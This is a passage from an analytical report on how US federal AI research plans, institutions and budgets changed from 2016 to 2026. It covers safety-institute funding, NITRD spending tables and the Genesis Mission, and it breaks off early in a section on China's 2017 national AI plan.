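Everyone starts from the existing list and comments on it. The headings are so broad that nearly any AI researcher can find their own work under one of them, which gives them a reason to defend that heading and no reason to oppose the others. Removing a strategy wouldn't free up money for the rest, because the plan doesn't allocate any. In the cover letter to the 2016 plan, the National Science and Technology Council told agencies that they would keep pursuing priorities that fit their own missions and budgets. Somebody who wants more work on safety can therefore get a new paragraph without opposition. To get safety ranked above robotics, they would have to persuade officials from agencies that care about robotics, and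 would gain only a higher place in a list that is explicitly unranked.

This explains the stable list without assuming a policy monopoly, which fits a field too young to have entrenched insiders. It also explains why the text beneath the headings changed more. Few people outside the safety field will notice if a drafting team cuts four research topics from a paragraph in Strategy 4, but many more people would notice if it cut the whole strategy.

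Outside critics tended to propose additions too. Gursoy and Kakadiaris, whose article is in the National Science Foundation's public repository, made six recommendations for the plan. They wanted it to cover:

- AI that reasons about cause and effect, and methods that combine neural networks with symbolic logic
- how people can oversee and correct AI decisions
- a reorganised ethics strategy, which would take over explainability from the safety strategy
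- risks and harms, in enough depth that companies could rate, certify and insure AI systems
- social scientists as full partners in the AI workforce
- civil society groups, alongside companies and universities, in partnerships

All but one of these would add material, and the exception would rearrange it. None would remove a strategy or rank one above another. They submitted their article in April 2023, and by the time the journal published it in August, the 2019 version they had assessed was out of date. The new edition already made some of the changes they wanted. Its summary put explainability under ethics, and it had new subheadings on multidisciplinary expertise and on more diverse partners.

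### What federal officials paid attention to

The plans are only one kind of document, and officials may have been more responsive elsewhere. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) covers 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020, all from the collection on the government's AI website. They include strategies, budget papers, technical reports and statements of ethical principles, and total about 2,300 pages.

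Schiff tagged each relevant paragraph in the documents with codes for the events, statistics, problems, solutions and stakeholders it mentioned, and for how it framed the issue. Most codes fell into two groups: "traditional" codes, which concern the economy, national rivalry and technical progress, and "transformative" codes, which concern social and ethical effects. Some problems and solutions, including safety and privacy, went into a third group, "hybrid", because officials often discussed them as ways to win customers' trust. Schiff then calculated each topic's share of each document, so that a few very long reports wouldn't dominate the results.

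Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events in the documents were traditional. Schiff used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland, counting victories in games, technical breakthroughs and adoption by industry, so AlphaGo qualifies although it caused no harm. The remaining events, which were scandals, disasters and protests, are the closest match to Birkland's sudden and harmful events. Schiff found very few of these, although there were many the documents could have mentioned, such as wrongful arrests, crashes of self-driving cars and hiring software that discriminated against women. Warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appear either.

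Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Rivalry with other countries was the most frequent theme in four. Officials tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements and say less about it when discussing solutions. They also often valued it as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for instance, warned that suspicions of bias could slow the public's adoption of AI.

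Four kinds of solution made up 53 percent of those Schiff counted: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training more skilled workers. These correspond quite well to the plan's headings on partnerships, long-term research, datasets and workforce. The plan's writers were working with the same ideas as the rest of the executive branch.

This suggests that officials did notice the advances in AI. They readily discussed games and technical performance, but mostly concluded that America should stay ahead and use the technology. The 2016 list was already meant to keep the country a world leader in AI, so it didn't need to change. Schiff argues that ethics was weak because many ethical proposals were either too radical for American policymakers or lacked a technical method that an agency could adopt. Privacy did better because engineers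 had technical methods to offer. If that's right, AI safety research had a similar problem. Agencies could fund defences against doctored inputs in 2019 because researchers had already defined the problem, while long-term safety still got only a paragraph.

Schiff did all the coding alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The sample consists of documents the government chose to put on its website and excludes speeches, hearings and lobbying. The study's biggest limitation here is that its figures pool five years, so they show what officials cared about on average but not whether their attention shifted after a particular advance.

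### Six months after ChatGPT

The plans did change. Officials reworded two headings, added two more, rewrote the safety strategy, and discussed GPT-4 within two months of its release. But they did not drop any goal or prioritize one over another.

The most obvious explanation for that is timing. Comments were due by March 4, 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT was released, so no commenter could have said that it changed the priorities.

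The excuse is weak. The drafting team kept working for more than a year after the deadline and had time to write about GPT-4. GPT-3 had also been out for some twenty months when officials asked for comments, yet many respondents still endorsed the plan's existing approach. Most comments mentioned ethics or safety, which the council took as evidence of "a heightened priority" for safe and transparent AI. In response, the team called research on trust in AI particularly important and added "responsible" to the title of Strategy 1, but otherwise left the list as it was.

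Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who would co-sign the research memo of July 2026, wrote in his letter introducing the 2019 edition that the government must "continually reevaluate its priorities" because AI was advancing so rapidly. The 2023 edition did reevaluate them, and reported that agencies and commenters still found the strategies valid. It didn't discuss whether systems like GPT-4 should shift the balance between, say, perception research and safety research. A government that was tracking capabilities would owe its readers that discussion, even if it concluded that the balance was right.

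The plans alone can't show whether research priorities changed in response to advances in AI. No edition came out when GPT-3 was new, and funding may have shifted even though the headings barely changed. In 2025, a new administration made the first request for an outright rewrite.

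## The United States, 2023 to 2026: new institutions and an ordered rewrite

The White House made a much bigger response to ChatGPT outside the 2023 plan. On October 30, 2023, five months after the plan came out, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The order required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing models, including by red teaming, and the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, data and models that they couldn't afford alone.

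### A safety institute beside the plan

Within days of the order, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Its staff were to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to improve the science behind those tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

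This was layering. The 2023 plan had already called for better testing of large models, but nobody reopened it to give that work more weight.

Congress also set aside little money for the new safety institute, up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, which was less than 1 percent of NIST's budget. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, reported that the National Science Foundation was funding 29 AI Research Institutes, which bring university researchers together around a theme, at about $20 million each over five years. That comes to roughly $116 million a year in total, more than ten times the safety institute's first allotment.

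President Trump cancelled the executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Zhang, Trump directed the change. Lutnick described the old approach as censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The center became the main government contact for companies that volunteer their models for testing, and it became responsible for assessing rival countries' AI. It kept the tests for cyber and biological risks.

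After that, CAISI's duties grew. Trump's advisers published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and at least six of its recommendations involve the center. Among other things, its staff were to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and convene those agencies at least twice a year. At an event on the plan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, called measuring AI models "still an open scientific question". He said the best current method was to have a biologist question a model and see how it answered.

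CAISI still had no law of its own to protect it from the next president, and Kratsios suggested at the same event that Congress could supply "statutory cover". In 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released draft legislation that would formally establish CAISI and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to it. The White House was using the word "safety" again by then, as Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days before the draft's release.

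A hundred million dollars a year would be ten times the institute's first allotment and close to the yearly cost of all 29 AI Research Institutes. Funding at that level would be a serious change, but a discussion draft circulates among members before they introduce a bill, so Congress is still several steps from appropriating the money.

The computing pilot, which began in January 2024 and was planned to last two years, also outlived Biden's order. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers asked for a "lean and sustainable" permanent version, and the National Science Foundation soon announced a next phase. Cairney's point that new organisations outlast the public's attention applies here, and these two also outlasted the order that launched them and the issuing party's time in the White House.

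### The request for a rewrite

In April 2025, NITRD's coordinating office, acting for the White House science office, published a notice about the research plan in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. In earlier rounds officials had invited updates, but this time they asked how the "previous administration's" plan "can be rewritten" to make the country the unrivalled world leader in AI. People had a month to reply.

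The request's wording shows that a change of president prompted it. GPT-4 was two years old by then, and the first reasoning models had been out for seven months. Officials did take newer advances into account by including AI agents and AI systems that can reason among their suggested research areas. They also said the plan should focus on work that industry is unlikely to do because it brings no quick return.

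The request was less of a break than the word "rewritten" implies. It lists twelve example areas the government could prioritise, and most of the old strategies are recognisable among them or in the surrounding text: long-term basic research, human-AI interaction, security, shared infrastructure, standards, the workforce, and partnerships with industry. The two missing strategies are those on ethical, legal and societal implications and on international collaboration. "AI standards, security and reliability" is sixth of the twelve, and the word "safety" does not appear.

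According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, officials posted 333 replies to the request after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions, compared with a little over 60 in 2022.

Two months after the comments closed, the White House made specific promises about the new plan. The text of the Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws and policies, commits the science office to publishing a new national AI research plan. It also has a section on three kinds of safety research: interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within limits that people set) and robustness (making it behave reliably when its inputs are strange or hostile). The administration promised two things here:

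- the new research plan would prioritise "fundamental advancements" in all three
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would launch a programme on them with CAISI and the National Science Foundation

These promises were more specific than anything in the 2023 plan's paragraph on long-term safety. "AI control" is also fairly close to the confinement research that the 2016 plan requested and the 2023 plan dropped.

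The reasons had changed, though. The Action Plan argues that frontier systems are poorly understood and therefore unpredictable, which makes them hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In punctuated equilibrium theory, this is a new policy image for old research. Biden's officials had presented safety mainly as protection for the public, while Trump's presented much of the same work as a condition for using AI in war. The new image probably helped the research survive, because an administration that disliked "AI safety" as a slogan could still want predictable weapons.

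The promised research plan had not appeared by late summer 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported on August 20 that the science office still owed an AI plan. On October 28, the April 2025 request was still the most recent item on the working group's page on the NITRD site. That page lists notices and workshops and omits the earlier plans too, so it would prove little without Stan's report. Officials took nine months to go from request to finished plan in 2019 and fifteen months in 2023. This time, more than fifteen months had passed by August. The law behind the plan calls for an update at least every three years, and the latest was due by May 2026.

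There is less evidence about the DARPA programme. Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, did not mention it when they discussed AI in their next two yearly memos on research priorities. That doesn't settle whether the promise has been met, because DARPA often starts programmes that such memos don't mention. The agency also funded research on attacks against AI models before 2025, so it could meet the promise with a new programme or by relabelling old ones.

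### What the White House published instead

While the plan was late, the White House published four other documents about research between September 2025 and August 2026.

The first was the memo *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), which gave agencies five priorities.

Two more documents came out on July 21, 2026: the memo for fiscal 2028 (NSTM-5) and a long report on American science that Trump had requested in March 2025. Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, modelled the new report on Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, which led to the creation of the National Science Foundation.

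The fourth was the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Congress requires a document of this kind after each new National Security Strategy. The White House released this one on August 18, and no administration had used the title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*).

| Document | Place of AI | Place of AI safety research |
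| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2027 memo, September 2025 | First technology under the first of five priorities | Two of four areas of emphasis in basic AI research; evaluation is an additional priority |
| Fiscal 2028 memo, July 2026 | First of six national missions, as AI for science | None |
| Science report, July 2026 | Last of four goals | None among its five main recommendations on AI |
| National security strategy, August 2026 | One of three battlefield priorities | None among the priorities or the twelve enabling technologies |

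The 2025 memo was the high point for safety research. For basic AI research, Vought and Kratsios asked agencies to emphasise new architectures, efficient techniques, the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", and robustness and security against attack. They also asked for better ways to evaluate the reliability and accuracy of models. An agency official could have quoted that paragraph in a budget proposal to justify funding safety research.

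Ten months later, the same two men, Kratsios and Vought, left all of it out of their 2026 memo. They still put AI first among the national missions, through the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The four AI items they asked agencies to fund were AI as an instrument of discovery, models trained for particular sciences, scientific data, and automated laboratories. The words "control" and "verification" do appear, but "control" refers to spacecraft guidance, large experiments and the manipulation of light and atoms, and "verification" refers to simulations for fusion energy and space systems.

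This may not have been a decision against safety research. Kratsios and Vought organised the 2026 memo around broad scientific fields, and other specific topics that had entries in 2025, such as polar research and ocean exploration, also disappeared. Agencies could still fund interpretability as computer science, which the memo tells them to favour, although the items listed under that heading range from algorithms to cryptography and do not include machine learning.

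Their principle of not crowding fields rich in private capital does not explain the omission either. It is a good reason to leave building large language models to companies, but a weaker reason to omit safety research, since a company usually earns more by making a model more capable than by explaining how it works. One could reply that the frontier companies now do much of the best interpretability work and have access to models that universities lack. But Vought and Kratsios had accepted the case for public funding the year before, and they gave no reason for changing their minds. They also signed the memo before most of the AI incidents of 2026 became public, so it is not evidence of how the White House reacted to those incidents.

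The risk that worries Kratsios in the science report is to the quality of science. AI makes it easy to produce plausible findings, but checking them still takes a lot of work, so false results could pile up faster than anyone can correct them. He compares this to a century of putting out small forest fires, which let dead wood build up until the big fires were much worse. He proposes automating the checking on the same scale as the discovery. Some of that work could help AI safety researchers, who also need to check the output of systems that work faster than people do. But his aim is to get reliable science out of AI, which is a different problem from a model deceiving its users or breaking out of a test.

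The national security strategy's aim for AI is "competitive advantage" in military and other security uses. The list of enabling technologies is alphabetical, so AI's second place does not indicate its priority. An appendix updates the official list of critical technologies. MeriTalk counts 14 areas in the updated list and Stan counts 15, with AI and autonomy as one area divided into 12 subfields.

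Stan's main finding is that open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, appears nowhere in the strategy's 24 pages. A year earlier, the Action Plan had a whole section supporting such models and described them as strategically valuable. Safety research was not the only July 2025 priority missing from the 2026 documents. Each document had its own drafters and purpose, and nothing obliged them to repeat one another, but the long-delayed research plan was supposed to make such promises last.

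### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition did not change, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Federal usage now extends the term to systems as ordinary as a spam filter. By late October NITRD was also using it retroactively, saying on its site that the AI working group had been coordinating "Federal SI R&D" since 2018. The budget dashboard had the new name, and one of the group's chairs was the National Science Foundation's acting senior adviser for super intelligence. The 2025 request for a rewritten plan was still on the page under its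 old title, but no new plan had been posted there.

The order makes word counts an unreliable measure of policy. Searches of federal documents would show a sharp drop in mentions of "artificial intelligence" after September 2026 and a sharp rise in mentions of "super intelligence", but neither would reflect a change in what agencies fund. Budget analysts will have to combine the two labels by hand, much as Baumgartner and his colleagues sorted old spending into current categories.

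### What the change of president moved

The new president changed names and official language quickly. Within five months of taking office, he had revoked Biden's order and his administration had dropped "safety" from the institute's title. Ethics had a separate strategy in all three editions of the plan, but officials left it out of the areas they suggested in 2025. In the Action Plan, they told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

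Most of the organisations survived the change of president, including the testing institute, the computing pilot and the working group that coordinates the agencies. The research topics survived too, and for a few months in 2025 they were more prominent in White House documents than in the 2023 plan, where safety and security shared one strategy in an unranked list.

Safety research fell in standing later, in July 2026. The election can't explain this, since the president and both signatories of the memo were the same as in 2025. Advances in AI don't explain it in any simple way either. METR's time horizon grew about fivefold between August 2025 and February 2026, which would have given an official who connected more capable systems with more danger a reason to move safety research up the list.

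Kratsios drew a different conclusion from the same advances. In the science report he pointed to agents that write entire software applications and run laboratory equipment, and to systems that prove new theorems. He argued that science should be reorganised to use them. This is a clearer case of tracking than anything in the three editions of the plan, because a senior official cited recent capabilities and set priorities to suit them. But he treated AI as a tool and a race, a view that Schiff had already found dominant in federal documents from 2016 to 2020. Officials who see AI this way can follow the technology closely and still have no reason to fund more research on its dangers.

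## US federal spending on AI research, 2019 to 2026

Spending is harder to change than the wording of a plan, and the United States has counted its federal spending on AI research only since 2019. In February of that year President Trump ordered agencies to favour AI in their budget proposals, which led to the first agency-by-agency count of AI research outside defence. Federal Budget IQ (2019) put the request for fiscal 2020 at $973.5 million. By fiscal 2025 the nondefence figure had passed $3.3 billion. Some of that growth is real and some comes from changes in how agencies count, so the figures need adjusting before anyone can compare them with advances in AI.

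### Core and crosscut AI

NITRD sorts federal computing research into about a dozen categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. In 2019 it added a category for research mainly about AI, which it calls core AI. The AI portion of research in the other categories is crosscut AI. For example, a new method for machine vision is core. A project to build a robot belongs under robotics, and the agency reports its AI portion as crosscut. Adding core and crosscut gives a total for AI without counting any dollar twice.

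In fiscal 2025, federal funding was $2,357 million for core AI and $1,834 million for crosscut AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was the biggest funder at $1,265 million, ahead of the National Science Foundation at $890 million. More than three-quarters of the NIH money was crosscut. A large part of what the government counts as AI research is therefore medical research that uses AI, and most of it probably has little to do with frontier models.

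### Joining the old tables to the new

The first two counts left out the Pentagon, whose AI research budget NITRD described as "not publicly available". This was a big omission, since Michael Kratsios put the Pentagon's AI spending at nearly $1 billion in 2019, and the White House budget for 2021 included $459 million for DARPA's AI research alone. In December 2021 NITRD (2021) added some of the Pentagon's crosscut AI spending but none of its core AI spending, and still gave a separate nondefence total.

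The report on the 2023 budget was the first to include the Pentagon's core AI research in its tables. The request for all computing research rose 23 percent that year to $9.6 billion, and NITRD attributed the rise to the Pentagon's new reporting. NITRD's web page on AI budgets still calls the figures "nondefense", although the totals now include Pentagon offices. The AI total doubled from $1,534 million in 2021 to $3,122 million in 2023, but without the $651 million of Pentagon money it rose 61 percent.

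The series below, in millions of dollars, excludes the Pentagon rows in the later reports. It includes the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, which NITRD counted as nondefence in 2021.

| Fiscal year | Basis | Core AI | Core and crosscut | AI's share of nondefence computing research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | actual | 628 | 1,115 | 24% |
| 2020 | actual | 798 | 1,426 | 27% |
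| 2021 | enacted | 955 | 1,534 | 28% |
| 2022 | request | 1,109 | 1,670 | 27% |
| 2023 | actual | 1,338 | 2,471 | 34% |
| 2024 | actual | 1,555 | 3,106 | 41% |
| 2025 | estimate | 1,604 | 3,337 | 41% |
| 2026 | request | 1,252 | 2,187 | 46% |

The "basis" column matters here because Congress doesn't vote a sum for AI. An "enacted" figure is the agencies' forecast of how much of their appropriation will go to AI, and these forecasts have been poor. NITRD first estimated 2020 spending on nondefence AI research at $1,118 million, then raised the figure to $1,426 million a year later. For 2024, the figures in NITRD (2024) add up to $2,263 million outside defence, and the next report raised this to $3,106 million. These revisions, of 28 and 37 percent, are at least as large as most of the yearly changes in the series.

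NITRD's explanation is that agencies receive and fund more AI proposals than they expected. That is plausible for the National Science Foundation, which chooses among the proposals researchers submit, but it doesn't fit the NIH's figures. The AI share of NIH data-management research is the same for every year within a report, even when NIH's budget changes, but rises from one report to the next: 6.7 percent in the report on the 2021 budget, 9.6 percent in the following report, 30.5 percent in the 2024 report, and 40.3 percent in the 2026 report. NIH staff are almost certainly multiplying data-management research spending by a fixed fraction and updating the fraction from time to time.

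AI has spread through medical research, so a higher fraction may well be right, but the table shows that spread as a sudden jump in whichever year the fraction changed. NIH accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in nondefence AI research between 2021 and 2023. Without NIH, the total grew 17 percent over those two years, from $1,201 million to $1,399 million.

### Growth without a jump

The core AI column is more reliable because it depends less on these fractions. Core AI spending outside defence grew 27 percent in 2020, 20 percent in 2021, about 18 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025. This was fast growth for a government programme, but it slowed as frontier capabilities advanced more quickly.

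Budget requests allow a more precise test because each one has a date. In the fiscal 2022 request, the first prepared after GPT-3 came out, officials sought 9 percent more for nondefence AI research than Congress had just provided. In the 2025 request, the first prepared entirely after ChatGPT came out, they sought 11 percent more, including Pentagon research. Neither increase suggests that officials were reacting to the model that had just appeared.

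The largest increase any president requested came before both models. In February 2020, when GPT-2 was a year old, Trump asked for 34 percent more funding for nondefence AI research in 2021 than agencies then expected to spend in 2020. Funding for core AI would rise 39 percent, while nine of the ten other computing categories would shrink. Trump's advisers presented the request as the first step towards doubling spending on AI research by 2022, as part of their support for "industries of the future". Their stated reason was American leadership, and no particular advance in AI prompted the request.

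Congress appeared to agree, since the 2021 total came out 2 percent above the request, but the match was mostly coincidence. The National Science Foundation expected to spend $582 million on AI, far short of the $831 million requested, and a higher figure for NIH filled much of the gap. Trump's pledge to double spending would have meant $1,947 million if measured from the 2020 request, and the 2022 request, by then President Biden's, was $1,670 million. But agencies actually spent $1,426 million in 2020, so the 2020 request was much too low a baseline for the pledge.

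### The 2026 request and what Congress did

The most recent figures, in millions of dollars, come from NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, published in May 2026. They include Pentagon spending.

| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| Crosscut AI | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| All AI | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |
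| All computing research | 11,218 | 11,631 | 7,832 |
| AI's share | 35% | 36% | 36% |

Federal spending on AI research rose 7 percent in 2025, and the president then requested a 33 percent cut for 2026. The request would also cut all computing research by 33 percent, so on these totals it did not protect AI more than the rest of computing research, even though the administration called AI its first research priority.

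Different agencies made different choices, though. The National Science Foundation's computing research would lose 57 percent but its core AI only 25 percent, so AI would grow from 45 to 62 percent of its computing portfolio. Someone at the agency or the budget office clearly protected AI. NIH cut everything, including AI, by about 41 percent, which its fixed fractions would produce whatever officials intended. DARPA asked for a quarter less core AI and 37 percent more research on chips, the only one of the twelve categories that grew across the government. These choices happened to add up to equal cuts for AI and for computing as a whole.

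NITRD presents the $2.8 billion request as support for the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The president sent the budget to Congress on May 2, almost three months before the plan appeared, so the request can't have been a response to it.

NITRD attributes the lower 2026 numbers to a drive for efficiency and to the tendency for actual spending to exceed requests. Spending in 2025 was 26 percent above that year's request. If the same happened in 2026, spending on AI research would reach about $3.6 billion, and the excess over the request would explain roughly half of the apparent fall.

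Congress then rejected most of the cuts. In January 2026 it gave the National Science Foundation about $8.75 billion, compared with the $3.9 billion the president had requested. Soon afterwards it slightly raised the NIH budget, which the president had wanted to cut by about 40%. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* noted in 2020 that Congress often pays little attention to presidents' "largely symbolic" requests. Actual AI research spending in 2026 was therefore probably much closer to the $4.2 billion of 2025 than to $2.8 billion.

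NITRD published the 2026 request in May 2026, after Congress had settled that year's budget, so no legislator had the AI table when voting on it. NITRD added a footnote that the request might not match final spending. If the report on the 2027 request takes as long, it will come out in 2027, well into the year it describes.

### No line for safety research

NITRD breaks down AI funding by agency and computing category, not by the strategies in the national plan. In the 2026 report, work on interpretability and control shares one of six focus areas under core AI with defence against cyberattacks, and the report gives a single sum for all six areas.

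Older reports at least name programmes. In its report on the 2021 budget, NITRD listed seven under the plan's safety and security strategy, without amounts. They ranged from a search for "Trojans" (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) to NASA's checks on ordinary software. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran or shared two of the seven, and the budget tables omit its spending.

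Any estimate of federal safety research depends on which programmes are counted. The narrowest method counts only those with "safe" or "safety" in the name. The National Science Foundation awarded about $11 million in late 2023 under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, some of it from private donors, and the AI Safety Institute could spend up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. Together that is about half a percent of federal spending on AI research that year. This estimate is surely too low, because it leaves out every interpretability or robustness project funded through an ordinary grant competition.

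A broader method uses the notes in which NITRD explained the large changes that agencies requested for 2025. Four of the increases had something to do with safety:

- $43.5 million for AI at NIST, the safety institute's parent
- $30 million for the nuclear weapons agency to build computing systems for red-teaming AI models
- $28.8 million for the Energy Department's research on trustworthy AI, along with privacy, scientific computing and student fellowships
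- $16 million for the Department of Homeland Security's work on AI security, software assurance and privacy

The items add up to $118 million, or 3.6 percent of the AI request. This total overstates the new safety work, since every item except perhaps the second includes other things, and it leaves out what agencies were already spending. A fair guess is that safety research gets between half a percent and a few percent of federal AI research money, depending mostly on whether security is counted.

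A reordering requires a goal's share of spending to double within two budget years, so that uncertainty affects what would count as one. Two House members proposed $100 million a year for the institute's successor, which equals 2.4 percent of all federal spending on AI research in 2025. That appropriation would be a very large reordering if safety research now gets half a percent of the total, but not if it gets 4 percent.

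The four requests had different outcomes. NIST asked to double its core AI budget to $85 million and got an estimated $47 million in 2025. The nuclear weapons agency asked for $58 million and got about $80 million. The president requested $82 million for it in 2026, while core AI funding fell at most other agencies. The nuclear agency's AI budget also pays for weapons work, so these tables don't show how much went to red-teaming. The pattern still fits the change of policy image after Trump's return, but two agencies over three budgets are thin evidence for that.

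### The Genesis Mission

The best candidate for a sudden increase in spending is the Genesis Mission, which is too recent to appear in the tables. Trump signed the order launching it in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research system. By July 2026 the administration had committed more than $5 billion to AI for science. That is more than the federal government spent on all AI research in 2025, and about nine times what the Energy Department spent on AI that year outside its weapons agency.

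The $5 billion is almost certainly not new yearly money. If it were, it would be the largest jump in the short history of these budgets. Congress raised the budget of the department's main science office by only about 2 percent in 2026. The clearest new money is $150 million that Congress approved in July 2025, before the mission existed, for AI models built on the department's data. The rest has to come from some mix of spending over several years, computers and programmes that the department would have funded anyway, and money that agencies moved from other work.

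Moving existing money could still count as a reordering, because the definition concerns shares of spending. NITRD has no line for "AI for science", so the nearest measure is the Energy Department's share of federal AI research, which was 13 percent in 2025 and would have to reach about 27 percent within two budgets. The department could also reach that share by relabelling, for example by counting a supercomputer as AI research instead of general computing infrastructure. In that case, its other computing categories should shrink by the same amount.

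Capability, rivalry and presidential priority all contributed to the mission. Kratsios justified AI for science by pointing to what recent systems could do, and nobody could have built such a programme around GPT-2. The language around the mission is about rivalry, and NITRD's section on supercomputing in the 2026 report begins with a "race for global technology dominance". But the systems had been improving for years, and no accident or foreign breakthrough explains why the order came in November 2025. The president chose the moment, as in February 2020, when the White House put AI first in a budget for similar reasons, with much weaker technology. Capability probably explains why the mission focuses on science better than it explains the timing.

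### Why eight figures can't settle it

The eight yearly figures give only seven changes, too few to tell a burst in spending from ordinary growth with noisy bookkeeping. Kurtosis, the usual measure of burstiness, can't exceed about 5.2 with seven observations, even if six of the changes are identical and the seventh is enormous. By comparison, Baumgartner and colleagues had about 3,300 changes.

Breaking spending into smaller units gives more observations but also more false jumps. The Energy Department's agency for high-risk energy research reported $170 million of AI research in 2019 and none in 2020, which reflects the timing of its competitions more than its view of AI. The National Science Foundation recorded $12 million for one new AI institute in 2021 and planned nothing for it in 2022, because it had paid in advance. A test for punctuated equilibrium would count such changes as abrupt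 policy shifts.

Records of individual grants would work much better. The National Science Foundation and NIH publish the amount, dates and a summary of each grant they make, going back well before AlphaGo. Researchers could sort the summaries by topic under one rule for all years and spread each grant's amount over its lifetime. This would give a yearly share for topics such as interpretability or robotics that wouldn't change when an agency relabelled its work. Ten topics over fifteen years would yield about 140 year-to-year changes, which is still few, but enough to see whether the shares change gradually or jump and whether any moved after GPT-3. The records would still miss most of the work of DARPA and IARPA, which publish much less and have produced a good deal of the government's research on attacks against AI.

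## China, 2017: a national plan after AlphaGo

China looks like the clearest case of a government changing course because of an advance in AI. On July 20, 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan, the country's first national AI plan. Sixteen months before the plan came out, AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. Eight weeks before the plan, it had beaten Ke Jie, a Chinese player whom many considered the best in the world.

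Many writers link AlphaGo's matches to the plan, usually by comparing them with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, carried one such account, *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017), two weeks after the plan came out. These accounts disagree about which match prompted the plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee credits Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017, while *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calls the March 2016 match a turning point. Most of the work on the plan took place between the two matches.

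### What came first

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2006 | The State Council's science plan to 2020 lists smart robots and sensors among its frontier technologies |
| 2015 | The State Council launches "Internet Plus", a policy to spread digital technology through the economy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
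| July 2016 | The government announces 15 research "megaprojects" to run to 2030, without a separate one for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first AI reports, including the national research plan |
| February 2017 | The government adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier's yearly report to the legislature mentions AI for the first time |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
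| July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan on July 8 and publishes it on July 20 |

The Ke Jie match came too late to explain the plan. AI was already a megaproject, and before the plan appeared, *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017) reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised one soon. According to Ding, the government also banned news outlets from covering the match, so it was hardly using the defeat to rally the public.

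The Lee Sedol match is a better candidate. Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the country's main search engine, rose more after it than at any other time in 2016. In April 2016 military researchers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions, with participants from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission. The workshop is good evidence that people close to power thought AlphaGo mattered beyond the game of Go.

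There is less direct testimony about AlphaGo's influence on the plan than the number of retellings suggests. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* relayed a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors, who had advised the government on AI, said the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. Ding's "Sputnik moment" quotation comes from the same two professors. They were well placed to know, but they said only that the defeats played a role, and later versions made the defeats the single cause.

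Two events in 2016 also fit that story poorly. The three-year AI plan of May 2016 came only two months after the match, and its stated purpose was to carry out the 2015 policy (CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). In July, four months after the match, officials announced their most important research projects for the next fourteen years and did not include AI as a separate project. Perhaps the list was too far along to change, but leaders truly shocked by AlphaGo would probably have found a way to add it.

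### The American documents and the Chinese proposal

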